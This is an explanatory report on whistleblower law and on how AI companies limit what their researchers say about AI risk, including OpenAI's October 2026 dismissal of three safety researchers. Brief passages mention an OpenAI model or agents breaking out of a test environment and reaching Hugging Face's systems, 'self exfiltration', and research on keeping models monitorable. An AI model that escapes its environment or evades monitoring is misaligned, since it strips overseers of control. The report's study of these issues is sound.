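### A post that reveals no secret

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco writes on X, "My employer's plan is reckless," and the company dismisses the researcher for the post, which contains no confidential information. The First Amendment to the US Constitution would not protect the researcher, because it restricts the government, not private employers. Most OpenAI staff work "at will", as Transformer notes, so the company can dismiss them for any reason the law does not specifically forbid. Connecticut has a statute that gives private-sector workers some free-speech protection, but the leading American AI companies have their headquarters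 in California.

Federal labour law protects some public criticism. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives workers the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. An employer may not punish staff who jointly complain, even publicly, about their pay, hours or safety at work.

This right probably does not cover the researcher's post. The post would have to be part of group action, or an attempt to start some, and concern the workers' own conditions of employment. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who, during a dispute with their employer, had handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of its programmes but did not mention the dispute. A group of AI researchers would have a better case if they posted together that launch deadlines were forcing them to work through the night and skip safety tests.

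The act also excludes supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement to hire, dismiss, discipline or direct other workers. Many senior researchers run teams, so the people whose warnings the public would take most seriously are among the least likely to have this protection.

The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, also reviews employers' written rules and contracts. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023) it decided that an employer may not even offer ordinary employees a severance agreement that broadly forbids them to criticise the company. But presidents appoint the board's members, and its decisions tend to change with its majority. The board replaced its test for workplace rules in 2017 and again in 2023, so the current test may not last.

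### Political opinions and confidentiality rules in California

California's Labor Code may offer the researcher more protection. Sections 1101 and 1102 forbid employers to control employees' political activities or to use the threat of dismissal to make them follow or avoid a political course. In 1979 the state's Supreme Court read "political activity" to include supporting a cause as well as a candidate.

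Much would depend on the wording of the post. "My employer's plan is reckless" looks like criticism of a business decision, and the company could say that it dismissed the researcher for disloyalty. "Congress should ban plans like my employer's" looks much more like politics. A researcher who supports a bill that the company opposes would probably have a stronger claim than one who only attacks the company, even if both hold the same opinion of its strategy. It is hard to predict how a court would treat a post that both supports a bill and attacks the company.

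In *Doe v. Google*, filed in 2016, a Google product manager sued anonymously over confidentiality rules that, according to the complaint, stopped staff from discussing their pay and working conditions, and from writing a novel about a Silicon Valley company without approval. The trial court threw out most of the claims because it thought federal labour law displaced them. The California Court of Appeal revived them in 2020, and Google later settled for $27 million.

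The appeals court decided only that the claims could go ahead, so it made no general ruling on what a company may call confidential. But the case gives employers in California a reason to define the term carefully. If a company treated every negative opinion about its plans as confidential, an employee could challenge both the rule and the punishment for breaking it.

### Reports to an authority

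Whistleblower laws protect people who report wrongdoing or danger, but most of those in the United States cover only reports to certain recipients. After the October 2026 dismissals, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quoted Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research organisation LawAI, on the law in California. He said that state law generally protects staff who report to the government, law enforcement or someone inside the company, but not those who give information to the press or private organisations. Bullock knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside AI safety groups, and thought there probably shouldn't be one.

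| Law | What the report must concern | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | A possible breach of securities law | SEC staff |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | A breach of a law or regulation | The government, law enforcement, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct it |
| California's SB 53 | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's AI safety act | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct it |
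| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | A substantial and specific danger, or a breach of law | Congress, the Justice Department or the employer |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | A breach of EU law in the areas it covers | The employer or an authority, and the public in limited circumstances |

The usual argument for these limits is that an authority can check an accusation while keeping trade secrets private, whereas nobody can take back a published secret. This is a good reason to treat a leak differently from a report to an authority, but it does not apply to a post that contains no secrets. Whistleblower laws do not help with such a post either, because they protect people who disclose information, and an opinion alone discloses almost none. The more carefully a researcher keeps confidential facts out of a post, the less it resembles the disclosures these laws protect.

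California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. The state's governor had earlier requested a report on AI policy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) named whistleblower protection as a key way to learn more than companies choose to disclose. The law, which followed the report, forbids developers of the most capable models from making or enforcing any rule or contract that prevents covered staff from reporting a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

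The protection for reports of danger covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing risk, according to Kodama and Chen (2026) in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for lab staff, so an engineer who notices a danger while training models may not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible. The danger must also meet a threshold, which Sayidali and colleagues give as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

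SB 53 helps other employees indirectly. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and bars them from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Section 1102.5 protects any employee in California who has reasonable cause to believe that a developer has broken this law and reports it to the right person. The San Francisco researcher could therefore report that the "reckless" plan departs from the company's published framework, and that report would be protected even if the post was not. If the company dismissed them after both the report and the post, the parties would have to argue about which one was the reason.

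Securities law gives staff of listed companies another way to report concerns. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a superior, a federal agency or Congress. A researcher who believed the company had hidden a known danger from investors in its prospectus could take the evidence to the SEC. The Act would not protect a researcher who posted the same accusation on X, and posting the evidence would probably break their confidentiality agreement.

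Congress may override some of California's rules. A House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would also override them and would let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Depending on the final wording, federal law could override SB 53's whistleblower rules along with the rest of the act. Section 1102.5 is more likely to remain in force because it is a general employment law.

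### European rules on going public

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 is unusual because it sometimes protects people who go public. OpenAI summarises the conditions in an appendix to its policy. Public disclosure may have protection if:

- the person has already reported the matter internally or to an authority, and nobody took appropriate action in the time the law allows; or
- the person reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest; or
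- the person reasonably believes that an authority would expose them to retaliation, or that someone may hide or destroy the evidence.

Kodama and Chen wrote that, from August 2026, the directive would give enforceable protection to people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act, if EU law governs their contracts. Many American staff would not qualify. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but Meta did not. The signatories promised not to retaliate against workers who give authorities information about serious risks, and they must remind staff of their whistleblower policy every year.

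If the researcher worked in Paris, the post would probably still not be protected. It accuses the company of recklessness, not of breaking EU law, and gives no facts to suggest that the company broke EU law. The researcher would do better to report a specific breach first and publish only if nobody acted in time. Even then, they would have to show that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.

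Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where the directive does not apply. British law covers dangers to health and safety even if nobody has broken another law, and it can protect a disclosure to the press under strict conditions. The worker must disclose information rather than just make an accusation, so "My employer's plan is reckless" would be a weak case in London too.

### The proposed federal law

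No single federal law protects whistleblowers across American industry. In the Right to Warn letter of June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that ordinary whistleblower protections covered reports of illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Sayidali and colleagues point out that this is still largely true. They give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had warned a government body in advance.

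Three Republican and three Democratic U.S. senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in 2025. It would protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Federal employees already have protection under that standard, and courts have not required the danger to be catastrophic. The bill would also stop companies from using contracts to force disputes into private arbitration.

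The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month, two of its sponsors proposed nearly the same text, extended to cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In August, Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. An employee who suffered retaliation could win back their job and twice their lost pay, but only if they had warned Congress, the Justice Department or their own employer. The proposal would protect the researcher in San Francisco for sending any of them a detailed account of the reckless plan, but not for calling the plan reckless on X.

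## How approval works in practice, as staff describe it

The published policies contain little about who approves a podcast appearance, or what happens to a researcher who embarrasses the company in one. Current and former staff have described some of this, most fully in the 2025 LessWrong discussion about whether safety researchers should take a public stance. Some staff who replied explained what kept them from calling for a ban on superintelligence.

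### Permission to talk to the media

Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, gave the most detailed account of how approval works. He supposed that large companies let only trusted staff talk to journalists. He added that these staff can hold alarming opinions as long as they are careful not to express them in interviews.

Nanda called this a repeated game, in which a researcher who causes trouble in one interview won't get permission for another. Causing trouble even once is hard on a podcast, because communications departments often demand editing rights. The podcast's makers have little reason to resist, since they want to interview other employees of the same company later. If a subject is missing from the episode, listeners can't tell whether the researcher avoided it or the company cut it.

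Researchers can also keep a warning but make it less quotable. Nanda's example was to say "self exfiltration" instead of "escape the data center" to describe an AI model copying itself out of its developer's control. Specialists will understand the term, but many other listeners will not realize how alarming the behavior is.

Nanda offered most of this as a general model of large companies, inside and outside AI, and said that practice probably varies a lot. He said much less about Google DeepMind itself. He wrote that staff there can say "a fair amount" about the dangers being real because public opinion has shifted, but that there are still limits. He said that in interviews that aren't purely technical, he says only true things, is careful with the more provocative parts, and avoids subjects on which he can't say anything worthwhile. These comments are good evidence of how an experienced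 insider expects the system to work, but not of how often it stops anyone from speaking.

He was also guessing when he described the penalties, which he thought would depend mainly on whether the researcher had disobeyed an instruction.

| What the researcher does | What Nanda expected |
|---|---|
| Says something provocative in an obscure podcast, blog or post | There is a good chance that nobody notices |
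| Says in an approved interview that the AI race is insane and should stop | The researcher probably loses permission to do media work, perhaps after a warning |
| Gives an inflammatory interview once, or without having had explicit instructions not to | The researcher might get off with a warning |
| Repeatedly goes on prominent podcasts, against instructions, to express inflammatory opinions | The company might dismiss the researcher |

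Nanda wasn't confident that a lab would fire someone even in the last case, because firing people is difficult, especially in Europe. He also thought a lab would be unwise to fire someone for their opinions and risk creating a martyr. Another commenter replied that he was crediting the labs with too much foresight, and offered to bet that they had already fired people in ways that made the labs look bad. Nanda agreed that companies sometimes do foolish things, and thought this more likely at a less bureaucratic, more top-down company such as OpenAI.

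According to Nanda, the staff who grant permission are there to promote the company's image and limit bad publicity. Nobody expects them to judge whether a danger is important enough to make public. Senior managers could judge that, but they are very busy, and staff need a good reason to involve them. If he is right, a company can withhold a warning without anyone there considering whether the public needs it.

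### The dispute between Nanda and Soares

In the discussion, Nanda argued mainly with Nate Soares, the commenter whose book calls for a global halt. They disagreed about whether a worried researcher should accept these restrictions in return for influence inside the company.

Nanda worried less about his own job than about the standing of safety researchers as a group. If they caused embarrassing headlines, senior managers might come to see them as "radical troublemakers" and listen to them less on important decisions. He was sure this had already happened to some extent, since leaders at other labs must have noticed safety staff repeatedly leaving OpenAI. He expected managers to prefer that their staff not speak out, but not to stop them or retaliate seriously. He recommended working internally instead, for example by circulating a memo, sharing examples of frightening AI behaviour in popular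 internal channels, or giving frank opinions on the company-wide Slack.

Soares agreed that honest attempts to change a company's culture from within were probably even more valuable for a little-known researcher. But he thought researchers who leave out their fears mislead the public. When they discuss hopeful technical work on a podcast, they give listeners the impression that scientists have the problem under control and consider the race acceptable. He wrote that listeners hear plenty of optimism but none of the horror that a greater than 5% chance of destroying humanity's future should inspire.

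Soares wanted researchers who thought the situation was ridiculous and that stopping would be better to say so in passing, in a friendly tone, without denouncing the industry for two hours. If a company withdrew permission to do interviews over such a remark, he thought the researcher should seriously consider leaving and giving that as the public reason. Otherwise, in his view, the researcher would be taking part in "alignmentwashing", in which a company uses its safety research to look responsible. He pointed to the news coverage of Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI as a sign that a public exit could make it easier for others to speak.

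Soares also thought that a researcher who left could do equally good safety work elsewhere, at least at Anthropic, where Evan Hubinger could apparently say such things and keep his job. Fortune (2026) reported that Hubinger still worked there when he posted his warning about extinction in September 2026.

Nanda accepted part of the criticism. He felt sad that someone who watched his interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast and assumed he was fully speaking his mind might draw false conclusions. But he thought the tradeoff was worth it, and that audiences should always assume that a person speaking publicly, especially for a large company, is holding something back. That advice is sensible but hard to apply, because listeners still can't tell what is missing or how much it would change the picture.

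Soares replied that AI differs from the subjects companies normally ask staff to avoid. An employer could reasonably object to someone who raised unrelated politics in every interview. But many of the field's most eminent scientists already say AI is extremely dangerous, and AI companies cite their alignment research as a reason to let them continue. An alignment researcher who says nothing therefore appears to approve.

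Nanda answered that a bad media policy is weak evidence about the rest of a company, because the people who handle the press have little to do with those who choose safety techniques or make high-stakes decisions. Soares agreed that big companies are often incoherent in this way, and suggested a test. If Google warned a researcher, perhaps out of bureaucratic habit, the researcher could explain why this subject is different and see whether senior managers overruled or confirmed the warning. Staff would learn something about the company in either case.

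They also disagreed about the effect of a mass resignation. Soares thought policymakers would be shocked if every alignment researcher left and blamed the race. Nanda agreed that the researchers would have some impact if they all spoke out, but doubted that this would damage the companies' claim to be doing safety work. Many employees train models to do what users want. Most of them aren't thinking much about the dangers of superintelligence, and a company could easily present them to policymakers as its alignment staff.

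Neither Nanda nor Soares gave much evidence about how much influence quiet researchers gain, or how governments would respond to frank ones. But both assumed that researchers leave things out of approved interviews. Nanda's account of this is stronger evidence than Soares's, because he works within the system, defends it, and gained nothing by admitting that his own interview could mislead people.

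He held back other things in public, but he stayed silent about a ban because he did not support one. He thought a ban was politically unrealistic, expected governments to carry it out badly, and did not believe alignment was so hard that every current plan must fail. He asked critics to remember that people may plausibly stay silent out of disagreement as well as fear.

### Fear of colleagues, employers and critics

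A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind, who had once agreed with Nanda, sided with Soares in the discussion. They remembered a "vague miasma of fear" about talking publicly at OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, at DeepMind. In hindsight, often nothing concrete seemed worth fearing. For a time they hardly cared whether they left OpenAI, but they were still scared of angering people enough to get fired.

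The former employee said that very few people in a company judge for themselves whether a statement is dangerous, and almost everyone goes by what others treat as dangerous. Someone who quietly works for influence in such a place may achieve little over the long term, and may even strengthen the taboo by obeying it. The former employee suggested thinking of something to say or do for which dismissal would be clearly unjust. Being fired for it would be a kind of victory, because it would expose the company's leaders.

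Nanda still thought that speaking publicly was a distraction for most people. Few safety researchers have a public profile, and their colleagues who build more capable models don't track what they say outside the company. A comment on the company Slack would reach those colleagues with less risk. Another commenter questioned the former employee's main example, that quiet lobbying in Washington lost out to more open talk of AI risk after ChatGPT appeared. The commenter noted that ChatGPT showed everyone what AI could do, so the shift is poor evidence that a few brave speakers can change opinion.

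Samuel Buteau, who wrote the original post with Mateusz Bagiński, presented private conversations with friends at AI companies as a single anonymised dialogue. In it, Buteau asks the friend to say publicly that an international agreement to stop the race would be better. The friend first objects that they would lose face with colleagues, and only later mentions that they might lose their job. Buteau is campaigning for researchers to speak and wrote both sides of the dialogue, so it can't show how common such fears are. But it fits the former employee's memory that their fear came more from the people around them than from any rule.

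Researchers also faced pressure to speak out. Buteau and Bagiński wanted their readers to praise researchers who join a lab and speak out, and to be deeply suspicious of the motives of those who join and don't. One commenter called this an attempted threat, which Buteau denied, comparing the norm to the dirty looks people get for taking too much pizza at a conference. Another commenter predicted that once safety researchers were expected to take such a stance, peer pressure to make extreme statements would become common, though a third thought this was still a long way off. Staying silent may also hurt a researcher socially if their friends belong to this community, so calling for a ban doesn't necessarily go against the researcher's own interests.

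### Serving staff who say they speak freely

Several employees showed in the same discussion that they could publish strong opinions. One of them, whom the others called Leo, is almost certainly Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff. He said he had been "repeatedly loud and explicit" about his views. He wrote that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to keep it from killing everyone seems really bad, and that he wished "we could coordinate" not to do it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Gao was still arguing this in July 2026, when he compared the coming explosion in AI abilities to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

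Another commenter, apparently a colleague at OpenAI, opposed a ban or pause but supported Leo's decision to speak his mind, and thought it important that employees at OpenAI and other labs feel free to discuss such things. Because this person disagreed with Leo, their support is better evidence of tolerance than an ally's would be, although it doesn't commit the company's management.

Leo was one of the most outspoken serving researchers in the industry, but even readers who followed the subject closely disagreed about what his statement meant and couldn't tell whether he was asking for a ban. Nanda knew that Leo's real views were stronger, but thought the statement was mild enough that even someone who opposed any government ban could accept it, for example because they believed researchers would learn how to build superintelligence safely before anyone was able to build it. Another commenter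 read it as a clear statement that the labs should not be racing now and that stopping would be worth a substantial sacrifice.

The Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable was blunter, calling humanity's approach to AI "incredibly reckless". The employee thought people at labs tend to be cagier than is ideal, and was writing partly to make frankness more normal. The employee was only about 70% confident in preferring a long moratorium, and was much more pessimistic about one that did not also cover improvements in hardware and algorithms.

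The same employee would probably have resigned if a large share of staff at other labs had felt the same way and no rival had been determined to race regardless, but didn't believe that enough people elsewhere were reasoning like this. A researcher in this position needs to know what people at rival companies privately think, and has little to go on except what they will say.

Another commenter, who did not mention an employer, supported a global ban or pause and expected the current approach to end with a superintelligence that kills everyone. The commenter had said this many times in conversation but had never written it publicly until a post asked for such statements. The commenter had lacked an occasion or a strong enough reason to do so earlier, and no one seems to have forbidden it.

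### Carlsmith's agreement with Anthropic

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith explains unusually clearly what he and Anthropic agreed about his public statements. He had written about AI risk for years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. He worried that the job would restrict or distort what he told the public, so he settled the rules with Anthropic before he started.

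He needs Anthropic's approval to write publicly about his work there specifically. He can write freely about anything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself and that the communications staff have not endorsed what he writes. He also planned to keep those staff informally updated on what he was going to write about AI.

Carlsmith, a new employee, showed the post to communications staff at both organisations before he published it. In the published version, he gives a double-digit probability that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building will destroy humanity's entire future. He also writes that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, that a wiser world would not let any of the companies try at present, and that Anthropic might one day need to drop out of the race on its own. Readers cannot tell whether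 the staff asked him to change anything.

Carlsmith's experience may not be typical. He was already a well-known writer, so he probably had more bargaining power than a junior engineer would. His opinions were also public before Anthropic hired him, so it would have gained little by trying to hide them. And a double-digit estimate is close to what Anthropic's chief executive has said. His disagreements with the company are more revealing. He thought he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical leader or employee there, and that he might have pushed harder for regulation.

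Carlsmith did not think the agreement solved the whole problem. He expected some informal social pressure. He also expected people to read his writing about AI differently once he worked for an AI company, and this could discourage him from writing at all. He would also know confidential information and have less time. If he found he could no longer write what he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. He did not promise to object every time Anthropic did something he disagreed with, so his later silence on a subject does not mean he approves.

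Marks also began the September 2026 warning about extinction with a notice that it was written in a personal capacity. This fits the arrangement Carlsmith described, although Marks may have agreed to different terms.

No approval system can correct a view that has already changed to suit the employer, a danger Carlsmith also mentioned. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, has listed some of the pressures that can cause this, including a social circle of colleagues, a stable job with high status, the pleasure of being in the know, and a reluctance to say something wrong or hurt people's feelings. Thomas has legally pledged half of a holding of Anthropic shares to charity and felt sure that the shares' value was only a tiny part of the problem, but accepted that outsiders might not believe this.

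### Checking with colleagues

Staff who don't need formal approval may still put their writing through a long review. In 2024 *Asks for Anthropic*, a list of requests to the company, suggested that it encourage staff to discuss their views with outsiders as long as they shared no secrets and didn't claim to speak for the company. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, replied that he already felt welcome to do so. But he routinely showed his comments to several colleagues and often redrafted them before posting, and he had done so with that reply.

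Hatfield-Dodds found that being accurate without revealing anything confidential was much harder than outsiders imagine. He asked readers to imagine a long conversation about AI risk in which they could not use anything they had learned from LessWrong. They would need an independent public source for every claim, and would have to replace any term or example that might reveal its origin to an informed listener. He guessed that most of his colleagues rarely wrote in public because it was "absolutely exhausting". He said people treated honest mistakes as lies, and called a loud minority in the AI safety community the most hostile people he dealt with.

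A critic replied that the real difficulty was that Anthropic's plan made so little sense that it was hard to defend. Hatfield-Dodds rejected this as closer to an insult than an explanation. A commenter who works on policy agreed with him, saying that people who have never handled highly confidential work underestimate the strain. The critic's explanation might apply to staff who want to defend the company, but it applies less well to those who want to criticise it, since they also have to leave out confidential information.

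Confidentiality can also hide reassuring facts, or at least let staff claim that such facts exist. Another commenter, who had criticised Anthropic several times, had been told more than once that its conduct "wouldn't seem so bad" to someone who knew what was happening behind the scenes. The people who said this could not reveal what they meant. Outsiders cannot check such a claim, and have no more reason to accept it than an unexplained warning.

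### Review of research at OpenAI

Former OpenAI employees describe a more formal process for papers and official blog posts. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) includes an early account, from August 2024, by Kokotajlo, who had left that April. He described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI considered rigorous debate about AI risks crucial, but didn't address who reviewed the research.

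Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's policy research, left later the same year and said that the constraints on publishing had "become too much". His explanation for them was less sinister than Kokotajlo's. OpenAI had become so prominent, and people reviewed its output from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on every topic that mattered to him.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes a former employee who remembered an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff searching papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. He said most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look, not whether it was correct. This influenced which projects people were willing to start, he said, since few want to spend months on something they may be unable to publish. A former researcher, perhaps the same person, told Transformer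 that claims about how good AI will be faced a "much, much lower bar" than discussion of its downsides.

Later complaints concerned economic research. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, which summarises a 2025 report by WIRED, says OpenAI had become more guarded about negative findings, such as data on the jobs AI might replace. At least two employees reportedly left over the issue. One of them, the data scientist Tom Cunningham, wrote in an internal message that the economic research team was more or less working as OpenAI's advocacy arm. The team's head reported to the executive in charge of global affairs, who also oversaw the company's political staff.

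If these accounts are right, OpenAI's published research could give too hopeful a picture even if every sentence in it were true, because favourable results would reach the public more easily. But a communications department won't always suppress talk of catastrophe. Transformer also argues that AI companies use warnings about catastrophe to present themselves as the responsible people who should build the technology first. Nanda, more mildly, thought that even a company that had decided to warn the public would want to choose the words itself and use its official channels.

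### How far the companies can be compared

The differences between companies in these accounts may be mostly differences between channels. Nanda described close control at Google DeepMind, but was mainly discussing podcasts and the press. Carlsmith was discussing his own essays, which Anthropic seems to leave mostly to their writers. The former OpenAI employees described a heavy review of papers and official posts, though some OpenAI staff seem to say what they like online. A researcher at Anthropic may face the same conditions for a newspaper interview as Nanda does, and a paper from Google DeepMind may go through a review much like OpenAI's.

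Only a few employees compared the companies directly. The Anthropic employee who reported little social penalty for radical views did not expect the same at other labs, and the former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind had felt more afraid at OpenAI than at DeepMind. The accounts also date from different years. Kokotajlo and Brundage described OpenAI in 2024, while the LessWrong discussion took place in 2025. These accounts all came before Anthropic and OpenAI filed to sell shares to the public in 2026, so they don't reflect any extra caution that the listings caused.

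The people who wrote these accounts chose to do so, and serving staff are still subject to the rules they describe. An employee who is barred from criticising the approval process can't say so, and the staff who feel most restricted are the least likely to join a public discussion about it. A serving employee's assurance that there is no pressure is therefore weak evidence, unless the employee also says something that such pressure would discourage. An Anthropic employee who calls the whole course of AI development reckless where colleagues can see it was evidently able to say so, though others at the company might not dare to. Former employees can speak more freely, but those who talk to journalists may have left on worse terms than most.

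## Deleted posts, and what happened to staff who spoke

Staff on LessWrong mostly described penalties they feared or predicted. Cases in which a company acted or a researcher left are better evidence of how employers behave. But the company and the researcher often disagree about the reason, and outsiders rarely see the documents that would settle the dispute.

### Deleted posts

An order to delete a post would be the clearest evidence that an employer controls what its researchers say about AI. There seems to be no well-documented case of an AI company ordering a researcher to delete a post about catastrophic risk or the company's own strategy, but it may happen without becoming public. A manager can ask in a private message, the researcher can comply within minutes, and both have reasons to keep quiet afterwards. If few people had read the post, outsiders may never learn that it existed.

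When a post disappears, the author may have got a fact wrong, readers may have misunderstood it, or someone at the company may have asked for its removal. Authors who delete a post because of a mistake or misunderstanding often replace it with a corrected or clearer version. A deletion with no replacement suggests a company request more strongly, but embarrassment could also explain it. These explanations can overlap. A manager is most likely to object to a post that is both alarming and slightly wrong, and the researcher can then truthfully give the error as the reason for deleting it.

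Deleting a post does little to hide it once many people have read it, because someone has probably taken a screenshot. An employer who wants to keep an opinion quiet does better to discourage staff from posting it, and staff may decide whether to speak based on what happened to colleagues who did.

### Departures in February 2026

Several people publicly left AI companies in one week of February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, posted a two-page, footnoted resignation letter on X. Sharma warned that "the world is in peril", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). Because Sharma was already leaving, we can't tell from the letter how Anthropic would have treated someone who posted the same words and wanted to stay. Hubinger, who was not leaving, warned about extinction seven months later, so his case is better evidence on that point.

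Tech Brew counted at least four prominent people who left Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in this way. It said that ethical concerns were common to the departures, but that the exact reasons varied.

The radio station KFGO listed three warnings from OpenAI employees in the same week. One researcher resigned after two years and explained why in an essay for The New York Times. She had "deep reservations" about OpenAI's advertising strategy for ChatGPT, which she thought could lead to users being manipulated. She too published her criticism as she was leaving.

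An OpenAI engineer wrote on X, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing." The engineer was alluding to widespread job losses, not human extinction. It is unclear whether the company responded.

OpenAI also dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed the upcoming release of AI-generated erotica on ChatGPT. The company said the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". The order of events doesn't show whether OpenAI dismissed her for the alleged discrimination or for her opposition, and even a genuine complaint could have been a pretext. Her objection concerned a product, not catastrophic risk, and she seems to have made it inside the company.

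### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, which The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026, is the most closely documented case and remains unresolved. All three worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can follow what a model is doing by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Korbak had previously worked at Anthropic, and Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, where he studied AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. At OpenAI she helped lead work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

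Korbak and Balesni had also helped investigate the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Afterwards OpenAI let METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, into the company for six days to examine what had happened. Korbak was METR's technical contact.

At first, OpenAI said only that the three researchers had mishandled information, in a brief statement to CBS News and other outlets. On 5 October, Nolan summarised further details from the press. The Wall Street Journal reported that the three were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI had not named the organisation, and the researchers had not commented.

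Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote that OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers and asked what it was hiding. Charlie Bullock, LawAI's policy director, declined to judge the dismissals until he knew what the three employees had shared and with whom. He added that a lack of legal protection did not make the dismissals right.

### The researchers' accounts

On 8 October the three posted separately on X and published a four-page letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. In the letter, Korbak and colleagues said they had followed the company's working norms. They argued that if someone could lose their job in October for conduct that was normal in September, everyone at OpenAI had to guess what was allowed.

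Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. The only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR. He said OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In his defence, he said that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, OpenAI had never carried out such an investigation before and was still working out its internal policies during it.

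Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a hint that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. He had been working on commitments between companies not to let their models become harder to monitor, which required talking at length to people outside OpenAI. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He called the official reason a pretext and invited OpenAI to put any specific concerns in writing.

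Wang wrote that OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for accessing an executive's email. She had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting work, and when she no longer needed it she asked the IT department to end her access, but IT failed to do so. Her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own without labeling them, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. The letter says she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to end her access.

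If these accounts are accurate, OpenAI used the same phrase, mishandling sensitive information, to describe one researcher's conversations with an auditor, another's contacts across the industry, and a third's use of an inbox. A colleague who read only the company's announcement could not have known this.

The three also responded to rumours. They said they were not the source for The Information's 1 September article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that might make the model harder to monitor, and that they did not know who was. They said they had no motive, because the article had undermined their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had also heard an allegation about the sharing of a board-level memo, which they said OpenAI had never raised with them.

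### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI replied on X the next morning. It said "a thorough investigation" had found breaches of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also said it had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) quotes the company as saying the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also praised the three for being willing to speak up and challenge ideas.

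The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not connect the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. It told NPR that all three had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The statement to NPR suggests that their contact with the evaluators was at least part of the complaint, which fits what Korbak says he heard in his meeting.

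OpenAI did not say publicly which rules the three fired researchers had broken, what information was involved or who had received it. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports only the company's general explanation that it needs "a high degree of trust" to do its work. None of the three agreed to an interview with NPR, and METR declined to comment.

OpenAI also gave NPR an internal memo that an unnamed research leader had sent round the day before the researchers went public. The leader "strongly" agreed with their recommendations. They had asked OpenAI to do three things:

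- give independent auditors lasting access, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised on 12 September;
- keep its most advanced models monitorable;
- support open discussion between its researchers and outside safety organisations.

OpenAI said in its statement on X that it was finalising contracts with auditors. This apparent agreement on policy makes it less likely that the dismissals were simply punishment for holding the wrong opinions. But it is easy for a company to endorse a recommendation, and the researchers feared that OpenAI would later use their dismissals as an excuse to limit the auditors' access.

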